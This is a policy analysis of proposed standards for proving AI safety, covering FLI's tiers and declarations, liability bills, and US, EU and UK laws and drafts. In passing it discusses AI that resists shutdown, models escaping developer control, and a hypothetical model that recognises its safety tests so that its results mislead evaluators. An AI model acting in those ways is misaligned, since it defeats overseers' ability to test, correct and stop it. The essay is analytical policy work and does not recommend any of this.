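In those standards, published on 5 February 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that companies in every other sector, from cars to sandwiches, must provide "satisfactory evidence" that their products are safe before release. In the questions and answers at the end, it wrote that AI companies should have to "guarantee their products are safe", "just like in every other industry". Requiring satisfactory evidence is the demonstration standard, whereas a guarantee, read strictly, is a promise that nothing will go wrong. Other industries do not have to make that promise. FLI itself wrote, a page before the questions, that the FDA approves drugs whose side effects are below an acceptable level.

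"Guarantee" also has a commercial meaning. A guarantee on a washing machine commits the maker to repair it if it breaks, but the buyer learns little from the guarantee about how likely a breakdown is. A law using the word in this sense would deal with compensation and require no safety evidence.

FLI calls the audit, the risk bound and the formal verification "guarantees" in its tier table and "qualitative, quantitative and formal proofs" in the accompanying text, so an audit with red-teaming counts as a kind of proof. FLI uses "controllable" just as broadly. It defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can control with a level of assurance suited to its tier, so one system can count as a controllable tool after an audit while another needs formal verification. These labels cause little confusion as long as readers can see the table, because each row lists what the company must submit. In the text,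 FLI also gives safety cases as an example of a deployment requirement, but no row of the table includes one.

The quantitative tier has a more serious ambiguity. FLI says a company must submit an assessment "bounding the risk of major harm" and offers three examples of how to do this. Drug companies measure side effects in trials. Nuclear operators estimate the chance of a meltdown, usually with fault trees. For AI, FLI refers readers to the guaranteed safe AI paper, which calls for a world model, a specification and a verifier. Producing all three for a general chatbot would be a far larger task than running a drug trial, and may not yet be possible.

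The same paper counts formal proofs as quantitative guarantees. A company in the quantitative tier might therefore submit a theorem like Ashby's, showing that its agent sends only approved commands, and claim to have met the standard. The regulator could reject the claim because the table requires a limit on major harm and the theorem does not provide one. But the company could point to FLI's own citation. A legislature that copied this tier into law would have to say which of the three models it meant.

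### From one proved property to "safe"

Tegmark and Omohundro's technical term, "provably compliant system", means only a system that provably meets its specifications. But their title uses the phrase "provably safe systems", and a reader who remembers only the title will think a proof of compliance shows much more than it does.

FLI made the same substitution in its 2023 policy, which labeled the top level "Provable safety" but required formal verification that a model meets a list of specifications. In 2025 FLI changed the heading to "Formal guarantees", which is more accurate because it does not imply that the listed properties add up to safety. FLI still treated controllability as central. To "guarantee" that AGI stays controllable, a company would have to prove, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off.

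A system can have this property and still be dangerous. In drills, the electricity company's operators needed up to 70 seconds to take over. If a fault could spread in 30 seconds, the agent might black out the region and then switch off when told to, so the theorem about shutdown would still hold.

A system may also lack the property that was proved about it. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a reply to his TED talk, describes a program that comes with a proof that it will halt within a day. The program keeps running because it has rewritten itself, perhaps through an operating system bug that the proof did not model. The company proved the right property, but about an incomplete model. The electricity agent that obeys too late has the opposite problem, because its proof is sound but the proved property does not include speed.

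The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has kept its call for an off-switch but changed the evidence it asks for. In February 2025 it asked for a mathematical proof. Five weeks later, on 14 March, its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) called for the government to "mandate installation of an off-switch" on all advanced AI systems. An inspector can check that a switch is installed. The February standards had tried to settle the much harder question of whether a highly capable system would let anyone use it.

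The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, one of the Future of Life Institute's 2026 bills, handles shutdown better than either. A court would consider whether operators could intervene "in time relative to the speed and reversibility of model action". A control that was impractical in realistic conditions would not protect the developer from a finding that its model was defective. This rule would catch the electricity agent that fails in 30 seconds, but only if the company had based it on a general-purpose model, because the bill excludes models built and used only for one narrow task. The rule also requires no mathematics. A developer would defend itself with drills, logs and test results, and the court would decide whether they were good enough.

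### Scientific consensus as a condition

FLI's October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement does not ask developers for evidence of their own. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

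This is a form of the demonstration standard in which the scientific community and the public are the judges. It differs from the earlier versions because no company can satisfy it alone. A laboratory with excellent evidence would still have to wait until most experts agreed. The statement does not define which scientists count or how large a majority is "broad". A formal proof might help persuade experts, but it would not be enough by itself, and they could reach a consensus without one.

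Signatories described the condition very differently in the same press release. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to Tegmark's strong sense of proof. Russell called the statement a proposal to require "adequate safety measures", which is close to what any regulator asks for. FLI is not responsible for these personal remarks, but they show how widely people who accept the word "consensus" can disagree.

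Others brought back the standard of proof when they reported on the statement. Hardin writes that 64% of Americans in FLI's poll opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported that about two in three US adults oppose creating it at least until it is "proven safe and controllable". The two conditions may mean much the same to a member of the public, but a developer would need to know whether it has to submit a proof or wait for scientists to agree.

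*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 repeats the ban with one small change. It requires a consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", where the 2025 statement had "will". Engineers widely agree that people can run a nuclear reactor safely, but a regulator cannot infer from this that a particular operator will. Applied literally, the declaration would end the ban earlier than the 2025 statement would. This may be unintended, and since signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, they shouldn't be read like a statute.

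For systems short of superintelligence, the declaration relies on testing, design rules and liability. Before release, chatbots must be tested for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. Powerful systems need an off-switch, and developers must not design AI that can resist shutdown or replicate itself. Highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" need independent review before anyone develops them. All of this belongs to the demonstration standard, except the design rules, which specify how to build a system but not how to check compliance. Whoever decides what is "obvious" would have great influence, because a company could avoid the review by persuading them that its system was plainly controllable.

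### Paying for harm instead of showing safety

In July 2026 FLI published two model bills for US states that deal mainly with what happens after an accident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability, which means that a developer pays for harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. It covers catastrophes that fall into any of four groups:

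- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within twelve months

These are severity thresholds, and the bill sets no limit on probability. It does not require developers to submit any safety evidence before release, so it adopts none of the three standards. A developer would owe the same compensation for the same disaster whether it had a flawless formal proof or no evidence, and would owe nothing under the bill if no catastrophe occurred.

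The bill's reasoning is also in tension with the case for provable safety. FLI justifies strict liability partly by finding that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of frontier AI, while Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof could make specified harms impossible. Both could be right if developers cannot provide such proofs today but may be able to later. However, a legislature would not require a proof if it believed that companies could not produce one.

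The Future of Life Institute (FLI) expects liability to improve safety indirectly. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), its two-page summary of the bill, argues that the threat of paying gives developers "a powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. This incentive works best when the developer can afford to pay for the damage. If a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, 200 times less. Liability would give it a strong reason to prevent a $1 billion accident but much too weak a reason to prevent the largest disasters, which FLI most wants to avoid.

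The summary also makes a good point about evidence: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Under strict liability, victims don't have to show that the developer was negligent, but they would still have to show that its model caused the harm. That could be difficult after a biological attack if the relevant logs belonged to the developer. The ARCH Act does not require developers to keep such logs.

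FLI's summary and its bill differ on which models would be covered. According to the summary, the bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill itself applies that threshold to the developer, which must have carried out at least one training run of that size. The model that causes the harm only has to be sufficiently general and dangerous. The bill would therefore cover such a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP if its developer had carried out another run that met the threshold, whereas the summary would exclude it.

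The Product Liability Act is closer to the demonstration standard. A court would decide whether a model was defective by looking at its controls, the developer's safety protocols and the pre-release testing, which should be "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". Developers would have to keep records for at least six years, including records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If the records were missing, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. A company would therefore have good reason to assemble something like a safety case before release, although nobody would need to read it unless an injured person sued.

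The Future of Life Institute returned to checks before release in the AI Threat Prevention Act of 4 December 2026, a federal proposal written by Hamza Chaudhry. FLI introduces it by complaining that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before an AI system is released. In the summary, FLI calls for independent safety testing and a ban on the most dangerous systems but mentions neither a proof nor a limit on probability, so the proposal combines a demonstration standard with a ban.

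### Has FLI given up on proof?

Placed in order, FLI's texts show a change, though a smaller one than the recent bills alone might suggest.

| Date | Text | What a developer would owe | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Compliance with protocols that outside experts audit | Demonstration |
| October 2023 | Summit recommendations | Third-party audits, and a licence for large training runs | Demonstration |
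| October 2023 | Safety levels | An audit, a risk bound or a formal proof, depending on the level | All three |
| February 2025 | Risk tiers | The same, with new triggers | All three |
| March 2025 | Action plan recommendations | An off-switch, and no work on systems that could escape control | None; an equipment rule and a ban |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | No development until scientists and the public agree | Demonstration, by the field as a whole |
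| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Tests, independent review, an off-switch and liability | Demonstration |
| July 2026 | ARCH Act | Compensation after a catastrophe | None |
| July 2026 | Product Liability Act | Records of reasonable controls and testing, if someone sues | Demonstration, after the harm |
| December 2026 | AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testing before use or deployment | Demonstration |

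FLI has moved away from both of the stricter standards in its proposals. Formal proof is a legal requirement only in the two tiered schemes, the later of which dates from February 2025. The later proposals also omit the numerical bound, although FLI still grades companies on quantitative guarantees in its AI Safety Index.

FLI's calls for testing and liability, however, predate any demand it published for formal verification. In the pause letter, it asked for outside audits and "liability for AI-caused harm". In US policy recommendations, the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked for thorough testing of advanced models whose weights anyone can download. It also wanted developers to be legally responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" against misuse. Under the ARCH Act, reasonable measures would no longer be a defence, so FLI has become stricter on liability. Scientific consensus is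 the newest of the three conditions and applies only to superintelligence.

The type of document explains part of the change. A model bill for an American state cannot create an international agency to certify proofs, and a declaration that has to suit trade unions, churches and consumer groups is unlikely to include formal verification. Urgency may explain more of it. In *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), asked for "independent, binding oversight" and for immediate limits on using AI to improve AI "until the research to make it safe has been done". Governments could start on both before anyone has solved the problem of verifying neural networks.

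Tegmark still pursues proof in his research. In a second talk called *Provably Safe AI*, on 30 November 2025, he again proposed deploying verified software in place of neural networks. His colleagues were verifying the messaging app Signal. He conjectured that as networks become more intelligent, it will be possible to extract a larger share of their knowledge into code. He did not ask for a law this time, although the superintelligence statement was only a month old. By then FLI was campaigning publicly for something different from what he proposed in his technical work.

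FLI has a good defence against part of the charge of inconsistency. Its tier tables keep the three standards separate and clearly distinguish an audit from a formal verification. FLI also deliberately asks for stricter evidence about more dangerous systems, and has intended this from the start. It wrote in the pause letter that confidence in a system must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", and in 2025 that nobody would want to test nuclear reactors in the same category as sandwiches. Slogans also have to be short, which leaves no room to explain technical ideas such as world models.

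This defence works for "must prove" on the summit page and for "guarantee" in the 2025 questions and answers, because fuller texts show what FLI wanted. It works less well where two standards apply to the same system. Tegmark's fallback would allow AGI on weaker evidence than FLI's table requires. The quantitative tier could mean a trial, a fault tree or a world model with a verifier. The off-switch requirement has changed from proving that a system will obey the switch to installing one. A company would need to know which version was the law before it could start work on complying.

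The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has consistently wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems are safe. A year after the pause letter, it complained that even careful companies keep experimenting until their systems become "manifestly dangerous", and only then consider stopping. But FLI has been much less consistent about what would meet that burden. Suppose a company finished a formally verified AGI tomorrow. Under the February 2025 standards, national authorities could certify it for use if it stayed within the compute limit. Under the superintelligence statement, if the system outperformed all humans at most cognitive tasks, the company should not have built it, and the proof would make no difference until the scientific community and the public were persuaded.

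## Which standard do current laws and bills set?

No law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to prove mathematically that its system is safe, and none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The three states mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. The EU also expects developers of the most powerful models to justify treating the risks as acceptable. The American federal bills of 2026 would mostly require developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe. The bills differ more in what happens to a model when the evidence is inconclusive than in what evidence they require.

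### In the EU, developers choose the pass mark

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it sets no limit on the risk of catastrophe. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including through adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

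The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a developer can comply. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Under the Code, a developer writes its own "risk acceptance criteria". For each main danger, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains why a model in a given tier is acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

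The tiers may include estimates of risk, in words or numbers, but they don't have to. One developer could promise not to release a model that can break into well-protected systems unaided. Another could promise to keep the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack below 1 in 10,000. Both promises would fit the Code, but only the second sets a numerical bound.

The developer sends the European Commission's AI Office its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This resembles a safety case, so the Code sets a demonstration standard. The AI Office does not approve models before release. If the Commission finds the evidence inadequate, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

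The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems come closer to requiring a number. They would probably cover the electricity agent, because the category includes AI safety components in electricity supply. Once the rules apply, the agent's maker will have to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, but the maker chooses the threshold. If the maker required the agent to send the right command in 99% of simulated storms and the agent passed, the maker could still know almost nothing about whether the yearly blackout risk is below 1 in 10,000. For systems like this one, the maker can also carry out the formal assessment without an outside body.

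### Three states require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with thresholds that the developer sets. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

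*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because companies have most of the technical expertise. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The law is partly a way to collect evidence for later laws, and the report says it should not be treated as final.

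SB 53 is a disclosure rule. If a developer honestly reported a 5% yearly chance that its new model would cause a catastrophe, the law would not stop the release unless the developer's own framework prohibited it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but it cannot penalise a company under this law merely because the risk is too high. A vague framework is also harder to violate. A court or an insurer might later use the information that companies disclose.

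New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". To defend a release, a developer would have needed evidence that the risk was reasonable, which amounts to a demonstration standard applied after release. The governor's amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring developers to persuade someone that their systems are safe, since a regulator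 could update the tests.

### A voluntary review that became hard to refuse

The Trump administration spent more than a year removing AI rules it considered burdensome, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Then, in June 2026, the president signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review. Participation is voluntary, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two members of Congress. The order therefore doesn't formally set any of the three standards.

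Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A developer in this position has to satisfy officials, so the practice resembles a demonstration standard. But outsiders can't tell what the officials require or how thorough the review is. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

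The White House's SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). How much this improves the evidence will depend on what the auditors can see and what happens when they object.

### The FRONTIER Act weighs risks against benefits

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July, has the most detailed safety test of the federal bills. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representative Lori Trahan's office said would turn the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. The July bill goes further than the draft for the largest companies.

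A "large" developer would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year. As in California, the framework would include "risk thresholds utilized by such developer", so the company would set its own thresholds. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough.

That second question applies only to a "very large" developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would examine the developer's records, staff and systems, and report at least every six months on whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions adequate to ensure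 that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given "the probability and magnitude" of both.

This definition mentions probability without setting a limit. If a verifier measured everything in dollars, with yearly benefits B, a catastrophe costing C and a yearly probability p, the test would be:

B > p × C, or p < B/C.

The same comparison produced the 1 in 1,000 limit in the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If a model's expected benefits were ten times larger, the permitted risk would be too, so a company has an incentive to overestimate the benefits. A model worth $100 billion a year would also pass even if it were certain to cause $2 billion of damage every year, which the bill counts as catastrophic.

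A verifier would not have to calculate this way and could give deaths much more weight. Each verifier applying for a licence would propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. One verifier might ask for a probability estimate or even a formal proof of some component, while another might rely on red-teaming. Unless the department's minimum requirements were detailed, two companies could face quite different standards under the same law.

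Under the bill, a company could publish an unfavourable report, explain its plans and keep selling the model. A very large developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the response. The bill would fine companies up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or submit the required reports, but it lists no fine for failing to reach the acceptable level.

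The government could still intervene through an emergency order if a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be "foreseeable and material". Under a literal reading, the Commerce Secretary could act whenever a material risk exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might give "imminent" its more usual meaning and allow intervention in far fewer cases.

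An initial order could last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could lead to penalties of $10 million a day and prison. If the company asked for a hearing on the initial order, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". So although the developer must produce evidence for its verifier, the government bears the burden of proof when it wants to stop the model.

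Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. The revised bill allows stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have blocked new state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models.

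### Who has to act when the evidence is inconclusive?

The other two main bills would give the government more control before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of one of them, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Maloy put the demonstration standard in everyday language when she said that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

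As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could presumably write a numerical limit into those standards, but the draft's sponsors have not announced one. Most measures would take effect after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately.

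Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which independent organisations test advanced models and none can be released without approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. It would also make the criteria easier to challenge, because a rejected company could argue over a published rule.

A separate group of senators has discussed a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could also block some models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. A duty of care usually requires reasonable precautions, which may not prevent a disaster.

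These differences matter most when test results are inconclusive. Suppose a new model can distinguish most of its safety tests from ordinary use, so its good results are weak evidence that it is safe. In California, the developer could release it after publishing an honest summary. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the model would stay on sale unless the Secretary had enough evidence for an emergency order. Under the SAFE draft, the evaluators would have to decide whether the model met the government's standards. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval. Only the MONITOR Act would block a release by default when evidence of safety is lacking, as the FDA's rules do for a new drug.

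### Fifty casualties is not a probability

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would put more of the burden of stopping a model on the government. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

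These figures set a threshold for the severity of harm, not its probability. The draft's only requirement on likelihood is that the risk be foreseeable and imminent, and it quantifies neither term. The harm must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

California's law and the July FRONTIER Act set the same severity threshold, which applies to harm from a single incident. A model could contribute to twelve separate incidents with 40 deaths each, 480 deaths in total, without crossing it.

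Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court and proving its case. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Companies would have their models checked by independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The evaluators would register with the department but would need no licence and could certify themselves.

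Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That seems right about the powers of other agencies, since the Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's own models in June without first persuading a judge. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary decisions, which matters when the criteria are secret, but the government would have to prove a danger while the company held most of the evidence. Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

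### Limits on capability

The SAFE draft also has a rule about "bounds" that is easy to confuse with the bound standard. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

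Suppose the centre allowed the length of the tasks that a company's models can complete to double at most once every six months. After two years, a company that obeyed could have models that complete tasks 16 times as long. Its compliance would not show how likely those models were to help someone make a virus. A slower pace could reduce the risk by giving researchers time to find problems, but how much would depend on how they used that time. FLI's cap on training computation works similarly.

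OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another kind of capability limit on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limit would determine when a company had to demonstrate safety. The proposal would need a way to measure capability and someone to judge the safeguards.

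OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks, for example if one runs behind strong safeguards and anyone can download the other. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected the use of perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

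### Britain's missing "safety-proof evidence"

The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps that this leaves. One is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". The phrase could mean mathematical proof, or evidence strong enough to prove safety in the everyday sense. The committee's chapter on the subject is titled "Pre-release safety evidence", without the word "proof".

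The surrounding recommendations support the everyday reading. The committee wants to fill gaps in the government's legal power to examine models, in the independent verification of companies' safety claims, and in the power to restrict or halt a release. The first two would matter little if safety could be established by a mathematical proof that a computer checks. Together, the recommendations describe a demonstration standard, in which a developer supplies evidence, an independent party tests it, and a public authority can refuse the release. At present, AISI can examine a model before release only if the company cooperates.

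The committee also found that the UK's framework doesn't define acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. It concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. The government would then set the thresholds, whereas developers set their own under California's law and the EU's Code. Ministers could choose a numerical bound, such as "no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths", or a limit on capability, such as "no model that can help a novice make a virus".

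The committee also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Parliament would have to decide whether a company breaches that duty by taking too few precautions or whenever harm occurs. The quality of a company's safety evidence would be central to the case only under the first version.

| Law or proposal | What the developer must provide | Who judges | If the evidence falls short | Standard |
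|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | A reasoned case that risks meet criteria the developer wrote | The developer, then the AI Office | Restriction, withdrawal or a fine | Demonstration |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as the electricity agent | Tests against probabilistic thresholds the maker chose | Often the maker itself, with later checks by authorities | Authorities can order corrections or withdrawal | Demonstration, with a self-chosen number |
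| California, New York and Illinois laws | A published safety framework and incident reports | State authorities check compliance | Penalties for breaking the rules, but no general power to block a risky model | Disclosure |
| June 2026 executive order, as written | A model for a 30-day review, if the developer agrees | Federal government | No stated consequence | None |
| Federal practice since June | Whatever officials request | Federal government | Delay, limits or withdrawal | Demonstration, with undisclosed criteria |
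| FRONTIER Act, July text | For the largest firms, evidence that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed private verifier | Recommendations, and an emergency order if the risk is imminent | Demonstration |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Access for government testers, and compliance with federal safety standards | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can block release | Demonstration, plus possible capability limits |
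| MONITOR Act | Independent test results | A federal regulator | No approval, so no release | Demonstration |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Access for registered evaluators | A federal court, if the government sues | The model stays available unless the government wins | Demonstration of danger, by the government |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Evidence of adequate safeguards before exceeding a capability limit | Not settled | The limit stays in place | Capability limit, then demonstration |
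| Commons committee's recommendations | Safety evidence before release, open to independent verification | A public authority | Power to restrict or halt release | Demonstration, with thresholds still to be set |

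## Could any developer meet these standards, and what follows if none can?

Legislators have mostly chosen some form of the demonstration standard. It is also the only one of the three that a frontier developer could plausibly meet today for a general-purpose model.

A law that required a mathematical proof of safety would stop every new frontier release. For language models, researchers have certified little more than GPT-2's response to tiny changes in its input, and nobody has written a specification of "safe" for a chatbot. A developer might offer to prove something narrower, such as that its chips stop working without a valid token. If the regulator accepted that as proof of safety, the rule would block almost nothing. If the regulator rejected it, the rule would effectively ban general systems until the science changed, though companies could still sell narrow ones like the electricity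 agent behind its filter.

Whether a developer could meet a numerical limit would depend on whose risk estimate was used. In late 2025 Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, on Liron Shapira's podcast (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control, if governments set no safety standards, at over 90%. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, Ball's figure would be a tenth of it and Tegmark's more than 900 times it. They were not estimating quite the same event, and neither gave a figure for a single model, which a regulator would need. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, thinks experts are guessing at the odds. A developer could more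 plausibly meet a limit on one narrow harm, such as an engineered influenza epidemic, if the regulator had approved a risk model in advance.

How strict a demonstration standard is depends on who applies it. Developers already produce much of what it would require, including Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's safety cases, and a lenient judge might approve nearly all of it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that reviews before release look at how companies build their systems and how those systems perform on tests, but neglect what the systems do once people use them. Tests also tend to cover dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A strict judge, however, could refuse every frontier model because nobody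 can rule out that it recognised its tests.

### A moratorium by another name?

Ball argued that regulators rarely require a company to "prove a negative". Aviation authorities, for example, ask a manufacturer for evidence about parts, such as evidence that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that its plane will never crash. A general AI model has no comparable list of parts and uses, so Ball doubted that anyone could say what its developer should have to show.

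Ball also argued that to learn whether superintelligence is safe, researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and study them under restrictions. If the law forbade building it until someone had shown that it was safe, nobody could lawfully collect the evidence, except perhaps a group with special permission. That group would then have a monopoly on a very powerful technology. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) similarly warned that rules that try to make models themselves safe, rather than only regulating their use, could concentrate power so severely that they destroy the society they were meant to protect.

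Tegmark replied that a company that cannot make a convincing case should have to wait: "reject. Come back when you can." Companies could choose any design, and the first to meet the standard would make the most money. In his view, this would lead AI companies to spend far more on safety than the roughly 1% he thinks they spend now. Russell likewise said in a statement to a US Senate forum that developers should bear the burden of rigorously demonstrating safety to regulators.

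Tegmark's main precedent is weaker than he suggested. He said the law requires a reactor company to show a meltdown risk below 1 in 10,000 years before it can start building, but that figure is a general safety goal, not a test for individual licences. Drug regulation is a better answer to Ball's trap, because the FDA lets companies experiment in stages before it decides whether they can sell a drug. An AI regulator could similarly license training and testing in isolation while forbidding release. A model could still escape or be stolen during the tests.

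Some people who want developers to bear the burden of proof, such as Hinton, don't want AI to stop. In October 2026 he proposed an approval system like the FDA's. According to ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that convincing the FDA costs a drug company about a billion dollars and that AI should face at least that much. But Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reported that he thinks AI cannot and should not stop, because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. These positions are consistent only if some developers could win approval. A drug company can spend a billion dollars on a trial that answers a defined question, but an AI company could spend the same amount and still have no proof of safety, because nobody knows how to produce one. Hinton's proposal therefore makes most sense as a demanding standard for demonstrated safety.

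Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, suggested in May 2026 that models should be released once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order that followed in June disclaimed mandatory licensing.

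Critics are right that a standard nobody can meet has the immediate effect of a moratorium. A moratorium may be the best policy, but legislators should decide openly whether they want one. A proof requirement differs from an ordinary ban mainly because a company can end it for its own product by producing the proof, without persuading a legislature to repeal anything. This is an advantage if researchers are close to a method of proof. If they are decades away, companies have little reason to invest in one and more reason to lobby against the law or move abroad.

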